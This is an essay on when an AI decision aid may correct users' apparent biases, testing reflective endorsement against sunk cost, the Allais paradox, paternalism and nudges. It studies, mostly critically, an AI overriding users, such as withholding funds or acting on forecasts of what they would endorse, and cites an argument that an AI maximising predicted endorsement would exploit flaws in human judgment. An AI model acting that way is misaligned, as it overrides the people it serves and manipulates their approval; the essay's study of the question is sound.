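# Which human biases may an AI correct? Reflective endorsement as a test

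## The problem of deciding which errors to correct

An AI system that helps people make decisions will sometimes detect what looks like an error by the user. Whether it should correct the error, and how forcefully, depends partly on what good reasoning requires and partly on whose decision it is. One proposed test is reflective endorsement, which a correction passes if the person would agree with it after having time to consider the relevant facts and arguments.

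A well-known experiment shows why such a test might be useful. In *The Psychology of Sunk Cost*, Arkes and Blumer (1985) asked college students to imagine running an airline company that had spent $10 million developing a radar-proof plane. The work was 90% done when a rival began selling a radar-proof plane that was faster and much more economical. Of 48 students, 41 said the company should spend the last 10% of the research money on finishing its own plane. Another 60 students read a version in which the company had not yet spent anything on the plane, and an employee suggested using its last $1 million of research funds to develop one. Only 10 of them said yes.

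A sunk cost is money that cannot be recovered whatever one does next, and the textbook advice in economics is to ignore it. In *Algorithms as A Vehicle to Reflective Equilibrium*, Ludwig, Mullainathan and colleagues (2025) put the aircraft problem to GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, which gave the textbook reply that one should ignore the $10 million and consider only what further spending would buy. This advice seems harmless, but it is less clear what an assistant should do if the company president reads it and still wants to finish the plane, or if the assistant controls the budget and could decline to release the money.

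The 41 students who chose to finish the plane were not necessarily all wrong. They would get a $10 million plane for one more million, while the comparison group would get a $1 million plane for a million. Arkes and Blumer noticed this and reran the second version with a $10 million plane, but the company now had to pay the full $10 million. Again, 10 of 60 said yes. No version offered a $10 million plane for $1 million with no earlier spending. The difference in value probably cannot account for a gap this large, but it may have given some of the 41 a reason to finish other than the money already spent.

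### Errors, biases and standards

An apparent error is a choice or judgment that departs from some standard of good reasoning, and which may or may not be a mistake. A bias is a tendency to depart from such a standard in a predictable direction. For example, finishing the plane is an apparent error, and the general tendency to keep spending money on something because one has already spent money on it is a bias.

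The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science lists the main standards that researchers use. Logic covers what must follow from given premises. Probability theory covers uncertain beliefs: two things cannot both be true with a higher probability than either one alone, yet people often rate the combination as likelier, an error known as the conjunction fallacy. Decision theory covers choice, and it rests on axioms, meaning general rules of consistent choice such as "if you prefer A to B and B to C, choose A over C". Someone whose preferences obey a short list of axioms will choose as if maximising expected utility,

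V = Σ pᵢ · u(xᵢ),

where pᵢ is the probability of outcome xᵢ and u(xᵢ) is how much the person values it. The values are the person's own, which is where the trouble starts. If the airline president minds waste for its own sake, abandoning the plane has a cost that the accounts leave out.

The standards can also be too strict. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* quotes Leonard Savage, a founder of modern decision theory, who conceded that some departures from the theory are "even laudable". His example was a bet on a remote digit of π, where full compliance would require the bettor to compute the digit even if doing so cost more than the prize. The same entry notes that preferring A on Monday and B on Tuesday breaks no axiom, since people change their minds. An AI comparing a user's choices across weeks could easily mistake a change of mind for an inconsistency.

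The right response to an apparent error depends on its cause. John Stuart Mill imagined a man about to step onto a damaged bridge. If the man does not know about the damage, his error is about a fact, and a warning is enough to correct it. In the bat-and-ball puzzle, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people answer that the ball costs 10 cents. They have all the facts, but they need someone to point out that the bat would then cost $1.10 by itself. They can then work out for themselves that the ball costs 5 cents. A motorcyclist who knows the accident figures and rides without a helmet because she loves the wind in her hair has made neither kind of error, so more facts or arithmetic would not correct anything. She has an unusual preference, or at least one that her adviser does not share.

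The aircraft choice could be any of these. Arkes and Blumer found that students given the sunk-cost version put the plane's chance of financial success at an average of 41 out of 100, against 34 for the other students, so some of the effect may come from a belief about the world. They attributed the effect to a wish not to appear wasteful, which sounds more like a preference. *On the Low Reliability of Sunk Cost Vignettes* (Białek and Biesiada, 2025) repeated the question alongside other sunk-cost stories in two experiments with 395 people. Between 74% and 79% still chose to finish the plane, but people who honoured sunk costs in one story often did not in another. Answers to the aircraft question were almost unrelated to answers about a prepaid ski trip (a correlation of −0.02). Białek and Biesiada suggest that different stories draw on different motives, including dislike of losses, a wish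 to stick to one's decisions, concern for reputation, and raised hopes of success, though they did not measure these motives directly. If they are right, an AI cannot tell from the choice alone what there is to correct.

### Forms of correction

A correction is anything an AI does to remove an apparent error. Corrections range from a remark to a refusal, and the table lists them in rough order of strength.

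| Form of correction | What an AI might do about the unfinished plane |
|---|---|
| Inform | State what the rival's plane can do and what finishing will cost |
| Prompt a second look | Ask whether the president would start this project today, with nothing yet spent |
| Advise | Recommend stopping, and give reasons |
| Change the default | Prepare a cancellation that takes effect unless the president objects |
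| Infer what the person "really" wants | Conclude from past behaviour that the president wants profit, and plan accordingly without asking |
| Override | Withhold the money although the president has said to spend it |

Public health has a similar scale. In *Nuffield Council response to consultation on mandating calorie labelling*, the Nuffield Council on Bioethics describes an "intervention ladder" that runs from doing nothing, through providing information and changing defaults, to eliminating choice. Higher rungs need stronger justification. *A balanced intervention ladder* (2015) objects that this treats every intervention as reducing autonomy, when some increase it. That objection seems right for the weaker forms of correction. A president who learns about the rival's plane, for example, has more control over the decision.

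The order is also less reliable for an AI than for a health ministry, because even mild forms of correction can influence people strongly. Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output and to discount evidence against it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 participants checked an AI's suggestions. They corrected fewer of its errors when correcting took extra effort, or when they already thought well of AI. If an AI tells such a user "I would stop the project", that may affect them much as a changed default does. General information, by contrast, can have very little effect. Arkes and Blumer gave the ski-trip question to 61 economics students who had encountered sunk cost in lectures and in their textbook that semester. Twenty of them chose the more expensive trip over the one they expected to enjoy more,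 compared with 22 of 61 psychology students who had never taken economics.

Inferring what someone really wants ranks high on the list because the person may never see it happen. The usual technique, inverse reinforcement learning, infers goals from behaviour. *Reinforcement Learning and Inverse Reinforcement Learning with System 1 and System 2* (Peysakhovich, 2018) models people as a mixture of a fast, automatic system and a slow, calculating one. It shows that an algorithm which assumes people are rational can misread their goals and suggest interventions that leave them worse off. The natural remedy is to build the biases into the model. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) does this by inferring preferences, beliefs and biases together from movements in a simple grid world, but finds that a handful of actions often fits several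 different sets of preferences. The airline president's decision is ambiguous in the same way, because love of the plane, horror of waste and overoptimism could each lead someone to sign the cheque.

### Paternalism

Philosophers have long debated the stronger forms as paternalism. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism*, Gerald Dworkin gives three conditions for it: one party interferes with another's liberty or autonomy, does so without that person's consent, and does so only because it believes the person will be better off. Telling the president about the rival's plane isn't paternalism because it doesn't interfere with the president's liberty or autonomy. Withholding the money for the president's own good meets all three conditions. If the president had earlier told the assistant to freeze any project that a competitor overtakes, the freeze would not be paternalism,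 because the president would have consented to it.

Two of Dworkin's distinctions bear directly on AI. A weak paternalist will interfere only with means that defeat people's own ends, while a strong paternalist will also interfere with ends that seem confused or irrational. A weak paternalist may therefore restrain a man who jumps from a window because he believes he will float, but not one who jumps because he thinks spontaneity is important. Dworkin also distinguishes a soft paternalist, who stops the man at Mill's bridge only to find out whether he knows about the damage, from a hard paternalist, who may hold him back even if he does. The philosopher Joel Feinberg defended the soft view, which allows us to supply information or point out defects in someone's reasoning but then requires us to respect a voluntary choice.

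It is unclear whether changing a default counts as correcting a bias. Cass Sunstein and Richard Thaler call such measures nudges, and defend them because they leave every option open and steer people towards goals they already have. Critics reply that defaults often work because people stick with whatever is in place without thinking, the same habit that makes them choose badly to begin with. If the president never gets round to objecting to the plane's cancellation, for example, the default has changed the outcome without making the president think any harder about the decision.

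### Three policies

One policy is for the AI to accept every choice a person makes and help carry it out. This makes sense partly because people know things about their own lives that no adviser does. Ludwig and colleagues give the example of a worker who saves more for retirement after a nudge but visits ageing parents less often as a result; bank records can't show whether that was a good trade. In *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026), 18% of respondents also opposed AI that tries to influence its users, many because they wanted to make their own decisions. But people do make mistakes, some of them serious. Ludwig and colleagues cite an analysis of New York City data in which 47% of people who received a summons for a low-level offence failed to appear in court. Moving the time and place to the top of the form cut that by 7 percentage points, so an assistant that treated every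 absence as deliberate would have been wrong about many of them.

A second policy is to correct towards the textbook standard, which anyone can check and which can be applied without guessing what the user secretly wants. This suits arithmetic very well. For choices, it works best where people are alike and nearly all of them err. Sunstein (2026), in *Paternalism after behavioral economics*, argues similarly about government that the welfare case for mandates and bans grows stronger when most choosers go wrong, that freedom-preserving nudges have the advantage when choosers differ, and that leaving people alone makes sense when they are also well informed and unbiased. In retirement saving, where people's circumstances can differ greatly, "save more" is sound advice on average but poor advice for someone about to be evicted. In an early trial of the savings plan Save More Tomorrow, 28% of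 the workers who talked their finances through with a consultant then raised their contributions at once, 56% chose to start at their next pay rise, and 16% decided against any increase.

The remaining policy is to correct only what the person would disown on reflection. Ludwig and colleagues set it beside its rivals with a little notation. Let D(X) be the choice that a person in circumstances X actually makes, and D\*(X) the choice the same person would make after careful thought with all the information feasibly available at the time. The error is

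ε(X) = D(X) − D\*(X).

Accepting people's choices as they are assumes that ε is about zero. Nudging people in one direction assumes that ε has the same sign for everybody, or at least on average. Correcting only what people would disown assumes neither, and its main advantage is that it allows for both mistakes and differences between people. Its drawback is that D\* cannot be observed. The president has not yet reflected and may never do so, and Arkes and Blumer did not ask their students to reconsider. According to Ludwig and colleagues, the person need not reflect at all, since an algorithm could do much of the work. This saves effort, but it also allows an AI to act on its own forecast of what somebody would think, which may be hard to distinguish from overriding their choice.

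### "Suitably corrected by reflection"

*AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (Irving and Askell, 2019) contains an early statement of the idea in AI safety. Irving and Askell wanted to train AI systems on people's answers to questions about what is better or worse, so they needed to say what those answers were evidence of. In a note near the start, they describe human values as roughly whatever causes people to choose one option over another, "suitably corrected by reflection". They include the correction because they expect the raw answers to be unreliable. People have biases and lack specialist knowledge, and some questions require more reasoning than a human can manage. The right answer may also depend on the community, as with how much of an investor's money a trustee ought to return.

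In Irving and Askell's fuller version, the right answer is the one a person would give if others had pointed out their biases and they had access to all the world's knowledge and unlimited time to think. Irving and Askell call this reflective equilibrium, a term that in philosophy usually means a state in which someone has adjusted their principles and particular judgments until the two fit together. Their ideal is more demanding than Ludwig and colleagues' D\*, which allows only the information a person could feasibly have had at the time. The right answer about the plane could differ between the two ideals if some obscure fact about the rival firm would change the president's mind.

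Most of the difficulty is in the word "suitably". The definition does not specify how long the reflection should last, who chooses the arguments, or what happens if two fair presentations of the same facts lead the president to different answers. It also does not specify which form of correction an endorsement would permit. Someone can agree that they made a mistake without agreeing that a machine should have acted on it. Irving and Askell acknowledge much of this, admitting to "a lot of subtleties". They do not assume that people would be perfectly rational without their biases, and they doubt whether reflective equilibrium is well defined for actual humans, whose moral judgments come from a messy mixture of reasoning and other processes.

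When uncertainty remains, they suggest that inaction is usually a safe fallback, which means delaying, gathering more data and letting people deliberate further. This advice is sensible for the large and possibly catastrophic decisions they had in mind, but it helps less with everyday ones. If the assistant holds back the last of the research money while it tries to work out what the president would think on reflection, the engineers stop work and the rival goes on selling planes.

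## What the test says

A famous early case of reflective endorsement began in May 1952, when Leonard Savage presented his axioms for rational choice at a symposium on risk in Paris. During a lunch break, the economist Maurice Allais, a critic of the theory, asked him to choose between some hypothetical gambles. Savage's answers contradicted one of his own axioms. He later wrote that he had thought the matter over, changed one of the answers and so "corrected an error". In *Savage's response to Allais as Broomean reasoning*, Dietrich, Staras and Sugden (2020) go through his account step by step and ask what kind of error it was.

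### The two Allais choices

Allais posed two choices. The first was between Gamble 1, which pays $500,000 for certain, and Gamble 2, which has a 10% chance of paying $2,500,000, an 89% chance of paying $500,000, and a 1% chance of paying nothing. The second was between Gamble 3, which has an 11% chance of paying $500,000, and Gamble 4, which has a 10% chance of paying $2,500,000. Gambles 3 and 4 otherwise pay nothing.

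Savage picked Gambles 1 and 4, and he expected many of his readers to do the same. Both choices are easy to sympathise with. Gamble 2 pays more on average ($695,000), but anyone who takes it might get nothing after turning down a guaranteed fortune. In the second choice, people will probably get nothing whichever gamble they take. The 10% and 11% chances of winning feel about the same, and Gamble 4's prize is five times as large.

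Yet nobody who maximises expected utility can give both answers, however they value money. Let u(x) be the value a person puts on a prize. Preferring Gamble 1 to Gamble 2 means

u($500,000) > 0.10·u($2,500,000) + 0.89·u($500,000) + 0.01·u($0).

Taking 0.89·u($500,000) from both sides leaves

0.11·u($500,000) > 0.10·u($2,500,000) + 0.01·u($0).

Preferring Gamble 4 to Gamble 3 means

0.10·u($2,500,000) + 0.90·u($0) > 0.11·u($500,000) + 0.89·u($0),

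and taking 0.89·u($0) from both sides gives the previous inequality the other way round.

Savage could see from the algebra that he had broken an axiom, but not whether to give up his answers or the axiom. Picturing the gambles as a lottery with 100 tickets persuaded him to keep the axiom.

| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble 1 | $500,000 | $500,000 | $500,000 |
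| Gamble 2 | $0 | $2,500,000 | $500,000 |
| Gamble 3 | $500,000 | $500,000 | $0 |
| Gamble 4 | $0 | $2,500,000 | $0 |

If one of tickets 12 to 100 comes up, Gamble 1 pays the same as Gamble 2, and Gamble 3 pays the same as Gamble 4. Savage therefore ignored the last column. Without it, the top two rows are identical to the bottom two, so both choices depend on whether he would swap a gift of $500,000 for a 10-in-11 chance of $2,500,000. He decided to keep the gift, so he stayed with Gamble 1 and switched from Gamble 4 to Gamble 3.

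Under the sure-thing principle, the axiom behind this argument, outcomes that are the same whichever option a person takes should not affect the choice. Savage illustrated it with a businessman considering buying a property just before a presidential election. He would buy if he knew the Republican would win, and also if he knew the Democrat would win, so he should buy without waiting for the result.

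The table is persuasive, but it shows only that the pair of answers breaks the axiom, not which answer is wrong. Someone who would rather have the ten tickets out of eleven could become consistent by keeping Gamble 4 and switching from Gamble 1 to Gamble 2. The table also adds a detail that Allais left out, which is that a single draw settles all the gambles. A person who takes Gamble 4 and draws ticket 1 can see that Gamble 3 would have paid $500,000. This makes no difference in Savage's theory, where only the prizes and their probabilities count, but Dietrich and colleagues note that it can matter in other theories of choice, such as those built on regret.

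Savage admitted that he still felt drawn to his original answers, and that in one important sense preferences, "being entirely subjective, cannot be in error." To explain the sense in which they can be, he described a man buying a car for $2,134.56. The man is tempted to add a radio, bringing the price to $2,228.41, because the difference seems trifling. Then he reflects that if he already owned the car he would certainly not pay $93.85 for a radio, and he realizes he has made an error.

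Dietrich and colleagues point out that Savage never says why the second way of looking at the radio is the correct one. He identified with it on reflection. A difference of $93.85 feels small compared with $2,000 and large compared with nothing, much as one percentage point feels small compared with 90% and large compared with zero. One could say that the man in the showroom is too careless about money, or that the man at home is too fussy about small sums. Economists make a complaint like the second when people refuse small, favourable bets.

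### Exact versions of the test

Philosophers have a more general account of adjustments like Savage's. *Justification and the Psychology of Human Reasoning* (Stich and Nisbett, 1980) describes Nelson Goodman's view that rules of inference and particular inferences justify one another. We drop a rule when it leads to a conclusion we cannot accept, and we drop a conclusion when it breaks a rule we will not give up. Goodman held that once the two agree, neither needs further justification. John Rawls named this state reflective equilibrium, credited Goodman with the idea, and applied it to moral judgments.

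Savage's change of mind fits the pattern, since he gave up a particular preference to keep a rule. But he could equally have kept the preference and given up the rule, and Goodman offers no guidance when someone finds both hard to give up. A person who hears Savage's argument and decides that the sure-thing principle is false may also end up in reflective equilibrium.

*Questions in Decision Theory* (Gilboa, 2010) gives a version that is closer to something one could try out on a person. Behaviour is rational for someone who doesn't want to change it after seeing an analysis of it, and irrational for someone who does. The analysis may contain arguments but no new facts, so a gambler who regrets a bet because it lost has not shown irrationality. Someone who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A has shown irrationality if they are embarrassed when a theorist points this out.

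Gilboa accepts that this definition has an odd result. Suppose two people both give the usual Allais answers, and a decision theorist explains the theory to them. The first understands the axiom and wants to change her choice, while the second does not follow the explanation and so keeps his. By the definition, the first was irrational and the second was rational. The definition suits Gilboa's purpose of finding out when the theory is worth teaching, because there is little point in repeating an argument that leaves people unmoved. It suits an AI less well, because an assistant that gave obscure explanations would class its users as rational nearly all the time.

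Gilboa and co-authors later split the idea in two. A choice is objectively rational if one could convince any reasonable person that it is right, and subjectively rational if one cannot convince the person who made it that it is wrong. Many choices, probably including riding without a helmet for the feel of the wind, are only subjectively rational.

*When Choices Are Mistakes* (Nielsen and Rehbeck 2022) gives a narrower definition, designed for a laboratory experiment on choices about risk. Violating an axiom is a mistake if the person would stop doing so once he or she "understands the full implications of the axiom and their choices". By this definition, the second of Gilboa's two people may still be making a mistake, because she does not yet understand and the test is what she would do if she did. The same test extends to any apparent error, which is a mistake if the person disowns it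 on reflection. If the person keeps the choice and rejects the standard it violates, the violation is intentional, though Nielsen and Rehbeck add that it need not have been conscious at the time. Someone who keeps both the choice and the standard fits neither description.

Ludwig and colleagues' considered choice, D\*, is broader still because it is also based on facts that the person overlooked but could feasibly have known. Neither later events nor a later change of taste turns a good decision into an error.

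These versions can disagree about the same decision. Suppose the airline president keeps funding the radar-proof plane because nobody has told her about the rival's, although every trade magazine has covered it. Ludwig and colleagues would call this an error, because she could easily have found out. Gilboa might call it rational, because it would take a new fact to change her mind. Nielsen and Rehbeck's definition does not apply, since she has broken no axiom. Now suppose she knows about the rival's plane and drops the project only when someone explains sunk costs to her. Gilboa would call her earlier choice irrational, and Ludwig and colleagues would agree that it was an error, provided careful thought would also have changed her mind.

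### Three assumptions about the error

Policies differ in what they assume about the error, ε(X) = D(X) − D\*(X). For example, three workers might each save 3% of their pay. On reflection, the first would save 6%, the second would still save 3%, and the third, who is behind on the rent, would save 1%. Their errors are −3, 0 and +2 percentage points.

Taking the workers' choices at face value assumes that every error is zero, which is true only for the second worker. A default of 6% assumes that people save too little, which is true on average, since the average error is −⅓ of a point. But if all three workers accept the default, their errors become 0, +3 and +5. The first worker is better off, the other two are worse off, and the total size of the errors rises from 5 points to 8. A nudge can be right about the average direction and still move most people away from what they would choose on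 reflection.

Recommender systems, such as those that suggest films or products, use the choices of similar people to predict what a person will choose. Ludwig and colleagues observe that this method treats errors as noise that averages out to zero among people with the same recorded characteristics. If similar people err in the same direction, the system learns the error and recommends it. For example, if most young workers with the first worker's income also save too little, the system will suggest 3% to the first worker too, and better prediction will only increase its confidence in that wrong figure.

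An algorithm that aimed at D\* would have to estimate each person's error separately. This differs from precision nudging, Ludwig and colleagues' term for using machine learning to find the message that will push each worker towards the same 6%.

### What the person endorses

"She would endorse the correction" can mean that she would endorse a general rule, one corrected choice, a policy of being corrected, or the corrector. Which of these she endorses matters a good deal when a machine makes the correction.

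A person can endorse a rule or a particular choice, and neither endorsement implies the other. Savage endorsed the sure-thing principle as a rule before his lunch with Allais, but he still broke it there. When he later endorsed Gamble 3, he was endorsing a particular choice. Similarly, the car buyer can agree that the radio was a bad idea without adopting any rule about extras, and may buy floor mats the same afternoon.

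Endorsing a policy of being corrected goes further than endorsing a single correction. In Save More Tomorrow, the savings plan described earlier, workers agreed in advance to put part of their future pay rises into a retirement account. They endorsed the whole arrangement, including contributions they might complain about when the time came. Conversely, a person could look back on ten corrections, agree with every one, and still want the assistant to ask first.

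Nielsen and Rehbeck's method combines a rule with a limited policy of this sort. To find out whether people really wanted to follow an axiom, they offered to make choices for them according to it. If someone selected the transitivity rule and then chose A over B and B over C, A would automatically be chosen over C if that rule determined the payment. Nielsen and Rehbeck regard this as a demanding measure, because people generally dislike having choices made for them. Accepting the offer is better evidence of commitment than just saying one agrees with the axiom. But the people who accepted were handing over choices between small lotteries to a rule they could inspect beforehand, and few AI systems are as easy to inspect as the transitivity rule.

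Endorsing a corrector means trusting its judgment before hearing it. *Legitimate Deliberation*, a forum post about which AI reasoning deserves trust, defines this with two people, Alice and Bob. Alice endorses Bob's opinion on a question if she expects that, on learning it, she would adopt it. In symbols, for a claim x and every probability p that Bob might assign to it,

P_Alice(x | P_Bob(x) = p) = p.

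Alice may endorse Bob on everything or on only one question. A user could reasonably defer to an assistant about compound interest but not about how often to visit her parents. The post adds that people should not always defer even to their future selves, who usually know more but will have forgotten what they had for lunch yesterday and may be drunk or exhausted.

All four kinds of endorsement can be actual or predicted. Endorsement is actual when the person has considered the matter and agreed, and predicted when it is a forecast that she would agree if she considered it. Ludwig and colleagues allow corrections to rest on forecasts, which can be wrong in ways that a person's own answer cannot. If an assistant acts on a thousand predictions that users would accept a correction, and nine in ten are right, it will have changed about a hundred choices that users would have kept, and those users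 may never find out.

Forecasts also create an incentive problem. *Legitimate Deliberation* considers an AI that learns to predict human endorsement very well and then searches for whatever would receive the most. The post argues that such a system would probably find and exploit some flaw in how people decide what to endorse. If so, the option with the highest predicted endorsement warrants suspicion even when the prediction is accurate.

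### Measuring reflection by stability

Because nobody can observe D\* directly, Ludwig and colleagues propose an indirect measure, which they call imperfect. They would show a small random sample of a decision aid's users the same decision again with different framings, suggestions and attempts at persuasion. If the users' choices stay the same, that is some evidence that they have reached reflective equilibrium, whereas a change suggests they probably had not.

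The proposal is attractive because it needs no textbook standard and allows for differences between people, and a company could run it now. It would also have flagged Savage's choice between Gambles 3 and 4, which depended on whether he saw a list of probabilities or a table of tickets.

A choice is stable if the person makes it under every framing the researchers try, but a stable choice can still be wrong. If the same error affects the choice under every framing, comparing the person's choices will not reveal it, just as weighing yourself five times will not reveal that the scales are two kilograms out.

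Some people are firmly wrong. *Could Man Be an Irrational Animal?* (Stich, 1985) describes experiments by Peter Wason and Philip Johnson-Laird with four half-masked cards. People had to name the masked halves they needed to see to find out whether, on these cards, a circle on the left always went with a circle on the right. They needed to unmask the card showing a circle on the left and the card showing no circle on the right, since a circle hidden on the left of the second card would break the rule. In one group of 128 university students, five got this right. Many of the others asked only for the first card. When the experimenters had them unmask both cards, the second card broke the rule. Many of them agreed that it did, but still insisted that they had only needed to see the first.

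People can also keep a belief after learning that the evidence for it was false. In a study by Lee Ross, Mark Lepper and colleagues, people tried to tell real suicide notes from fake ones and received made-up feedback on how well they were doing. The experimenters then told them the feedback was made up and showed each person the instruction sheet that had assigned him or her to succeed or fail. Those assigned to succeed still rated their own ability much higher than those assigned to fail rated theirs.

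The versions of the test give different results for the card players who insist on their answer. By Gilboa's definition they are rational, because they have seen the analysis and do not want to change. By Ludwig and colleagues' definition they are in error, because someone who fully understood the problem would answer differently. The second verdict is surely better, but it does not come from anything the players have said. Someone else has to judge, by a standard of logic, that they do not fully understand the problem.

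A defender of the stability measure could reply that the researchers had not tried enough frames. When Wason and Johnson-Laird's group replaced abstract cards with envelopes, and asked which ones to turn over to check that every sealed letter had a fivepenny stamp, 22 of 24 people answered correctly. Perhaps some of those who insisted on their answer about the circles would have changed it after seeing the envelopes. This is a fair point, and it suggests that an assistant should try a different example with a stubborn user before concluding anything. But whoever picked the envelopes knew which answer they were meant to bring out, and a random set of frames might never have included them.

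Ludwig and colleagues suggest a second measure, based on what psychologists know about particular biases. A doctor who has seen a dozen positive cases in a row may expect a negative one next, so a diagnosis made after a mixed run of cases is probably closer to what the doctor would conclude on reflection. This measure can identify an error even when the doctor is quite sure of the diagnosis. But using it means putting a known pattern of error ahead of the doctor's own opinion, which sacrifices some of the respect for individual judgment that made the test attractive.

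### When people accept a bad rule

The card players were wrong about one puzzle, but Stich and Nisbett argue that people may also accept a wrong general rule, apply it consistently, and approve of the results. These people's rules and judgments would then fit together as Goodman required.

Their main example is the gambler's fallacy, the belief that in a fair game an outcome becomes more likely the longer it has failed to appear. Plenty of gamblers bet this way. In the 1874 edition of his textbook *Elements of Logic*, the logician Henry Coppée taught students that if a face of a die has not come up in very many throws, its chances grow "stronger and stronger" until they come close to certainty. Coppée was a professor of philosophy at the University of Pennsylvania when the book first appeared, so it is hard to attribute the passage to a lack of reflection.

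Another example is closer to what a person might bring to an AI. Of 664 patients who received a treatment, 581 recovered. Of 328 who did not receive it, 287 recovered. The recovery rate was 87.5% in both groups, but many people conclude from figures like these that the treatment works, and explain that most of those who had it got better. If a user reasons this way about an expensive remedy, and would defend the reasoning if asked, her decision to buy it may pass the test of reflective endorsement.

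One reply is that these people have not reflected enough. Stich and Nisbett agree that a little teaching often changes people's minds. They would ask a believer in the gambler's fallacy whether past throws of the dice have any causal effect on future ones and, if not, how the odds could change. People who reached the second question were usually open to the correct rule. But Stich and Nisbett also made a few people doubt the correct rule by arguing that a fair coin must produce roughly equal numbers of heads and tails in the long run, so a run of heads has to be followed by extra tails. They stopped before converting anybody, for moral reasons. As far as they could tell, a sound rule is no easier to teach than an unsound one that seems plausible, and they concluded that reflection could lead the same person to different results.

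Their evidence is somewhat thin. They acknowledge that parts are anecdote and conjecture, and that some of the studies they cite show little about whether people accepted the rule behind their reasoning. Even so, the objection requires only a few people like Coppée, and there have probably been others since him.

The philosopher L. J. Cohen defended ordinary reasoners in 1981. *Rationality and reflective equilibrium* (1994) summarises his defence as the claim that the norms of reasoning and people's ability to reason cannot diverge, because one process determines both. Philosophers work out the norms by putting human intuitions about good reasoning in order, and an account of people's ability to reason starts from the same intuitions. If Cohen is right, wrong answers in experiments must be slips in using a sound ability, as when a fluent speaker stumbles over a sentence.

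This gives the test some support. If errors are slips, people should recognise them when they look again, as most people do with the bat-and-ball problem. Cohen is also right that a standard of reasoning has to come from human judgment somewhere. His argument is less convincing about individuals. Even if people in general have sound intuitions about chance, Coppée may not have had them, and a particular gambler may not recover them by thinking harder. Stich argued that philosophical arguments of this kind cannot rule out evidence of systematic irrationality. In a later paper, *Reflective Equilibrium, Analytic Epistemology and the Problem of Cognitive Diversity*, he went further and denied that reflective equilibrium can settle which of several ways of thinking people should use.

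Stich and Nisbett considered replacing the gambler's own reflection with that of experts, so that a rule is justified if recognised authorities on inference would accept it. This handles the cases of the gambler, the textbook and the useless treatment. But it would mean that anyone who says "the experts are wrong about this rule" is contradicting himself, when he is at worst foolish. So they settled on a looser account, in which calling a rule justified means saying that it fits the reflective practice of whichever people the speaker thinks appropriate. When speakers disagree about who those people are, Stich and Nisbett expected that some of the disputes could not be resolved rationally and would be decided by things like social power and personal style.

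Whether an AI should correct a bias depends largely on whether there is something besides opinion to check it against. Past rolls of fair dice don't affect the next one, whatever a gambler concludes on reflection, and an assistant that knows this should say so plainly even to a user who will never agree. Reflective endorsement should not decide what the assistant says about the odds. There is a better case for letting it decide whether the gambler keeps betting, because the money is his and he may enjoy the game. With the Allais choices, even deferring to experts, as Stich and Nisbett proposed, doesn't settle the question, because Savage and Allais were both experts and they disagreed.

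### What Savage's example allows others to do

Behavioural economists often justify nudges by appealing to people's own standards. Richard Thaler has written that he and Cass Sunstein "just want to reduce what people would themselves call errors". Their book *Nudge* describes bad decisions as ones people would not have made if they had paid full attention and had complete information, unlimited cognitive abilities and complete self-control. Savage seems to be an ideal example, because he called his own choice an error.

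Dietrich and colleagues argue that Savage's testimony does not help. They look for a fault in his preference for Gamble 4 that nearly everyone would recognise, and find none. He did not lack information, because he had the prizes and the probabilities in front of him. He did not lack self-control, because he was not choosing against his better judgment. He did not make a mistake in reasoning, because the preference was an immediate reaction. Saying that he failed to consider the tickets only restates that he looked at the problem in one way when he could have looked at it in another. In their reading, the first preference was an error because Savage approved of the second way of looking. He had good reason to approve of it, since his whole theory works with tables of that kind.

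Other people may not share his approval. Dietrich and colleagues imagine an interviewer leading someone who knows no decision theory through the same steps. She accepts that the tickets represent the gambles fairly. She finds that she would keep the $500,000 if only tickets 1 to 11 were in play, and the reasoning from there to Gamble 3 seems right to her. Her new preference for Gamble 3, which comes from the table, now contradicts her earlier preference for Gamble 4, which she still has.

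They argue that reasoning can do no more at this point. They draw on the philosopher John Broome, who holds that reasoning can give a person a new attitude but cannot remove an old one. Savage said that when he noticed a contradiction among his preferences, he would find that at least one of them had faded. But the woman's preference for Gamble 4 may not be the one that fades, and if it does, it may return when she sees the list of probabilities again. When the psychologists Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky presented Savage's argument to a small group of people who had given the usual answers, most of them kept their answers.

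Savage thought the sure-thing principle had a claim to be universal, like a rule of logic, and Dietrich and colleagues accept that he was entitled to keep arguing for it with people who had considered it carefully and rejected it. Similarly, an AI can draw the table of tickets, explain why the last column should not matter, and ask whether the user wants to change her answer. But if she studies the table and says she still wants Gamble 4, Savage's example gives the AI no grounds for buying her Gamble 3.

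## Telling an error from a preference

Savage discovered his inconsistency because Allais had designed two choices to expose it. An assistant sees only everyday choices, such as a user turning down a bet or continuing to pay for a gym, and has to work out which might be errors before it asks the user to reflect on them. If it does this badly, it will miss real errors and pester people about their preferences.

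### Where a choice can go wrong

In *When Are Decisions Improvable?*, Bernheim, Lucia and colleagues (2026) call a choice improvable if a planner with the same information, the person's own aims and perfect powers of calculation would choose differently. A good choice solves the problem

max u(F(x)), for x in X,

where X is the set of available actions, F(x) gives the chances of each consequence of action x, and u ranks those prospects by the person's own aims.

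A choice can go wrong in three ways. In a characterisation failure, the person has the wrong idea of the options or their consequences, like a president who has never heard of the rival's plane. In a judgment failure, the person understands the options but ranks them by something other than their own aims. In an optimisation failure, the person understands the options and ranks by their own aims but doesn't find the best option, perhaps because they looked at only the first three of forty flights.

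Bernheim and colleagues doubt that anyone could prove a judgment failure. To support the claim that people drink too much soda because they give too little weight to their health, one could show that they never thought about their health, underestimate the risk of diabetes, or don't realise what living with diabetes is like. But these are all characterisation failures. Someone who knows all the consequences and still thinks the drink is worth it is in the same position as the motorcyclist without a helmet.

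If the drinker says, after some thought, "I was caring about the wrong things," that is some evidence of an earlier error, as a supporter of reflective endorsement might argue. But it is hard to tell whether the drinker has recognized an error or only changed tastes, and Ludwig and colleagues do not count a change of taste as showing an earlier error. An assistant can identify errors more reliably by looking for misunderstandings and failed searches.

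### Three ways of looking for errors

Bernheim and colleagues tested three methods of detection in experiments with more than 4,000 people and 74,000 decisions. A typical choice was between $23 for certain and an 80% chance of $30. The gamble is worth $24 on average, so someone who cared only about average winnings would take it. If the certain sum were $25, the same person would take the certain sum. The researchers set the amounts so that such a person would choose the certain sum half the time. Participants chose it about three-quarters of the time, a pattern known as small-stakes risk aversion.

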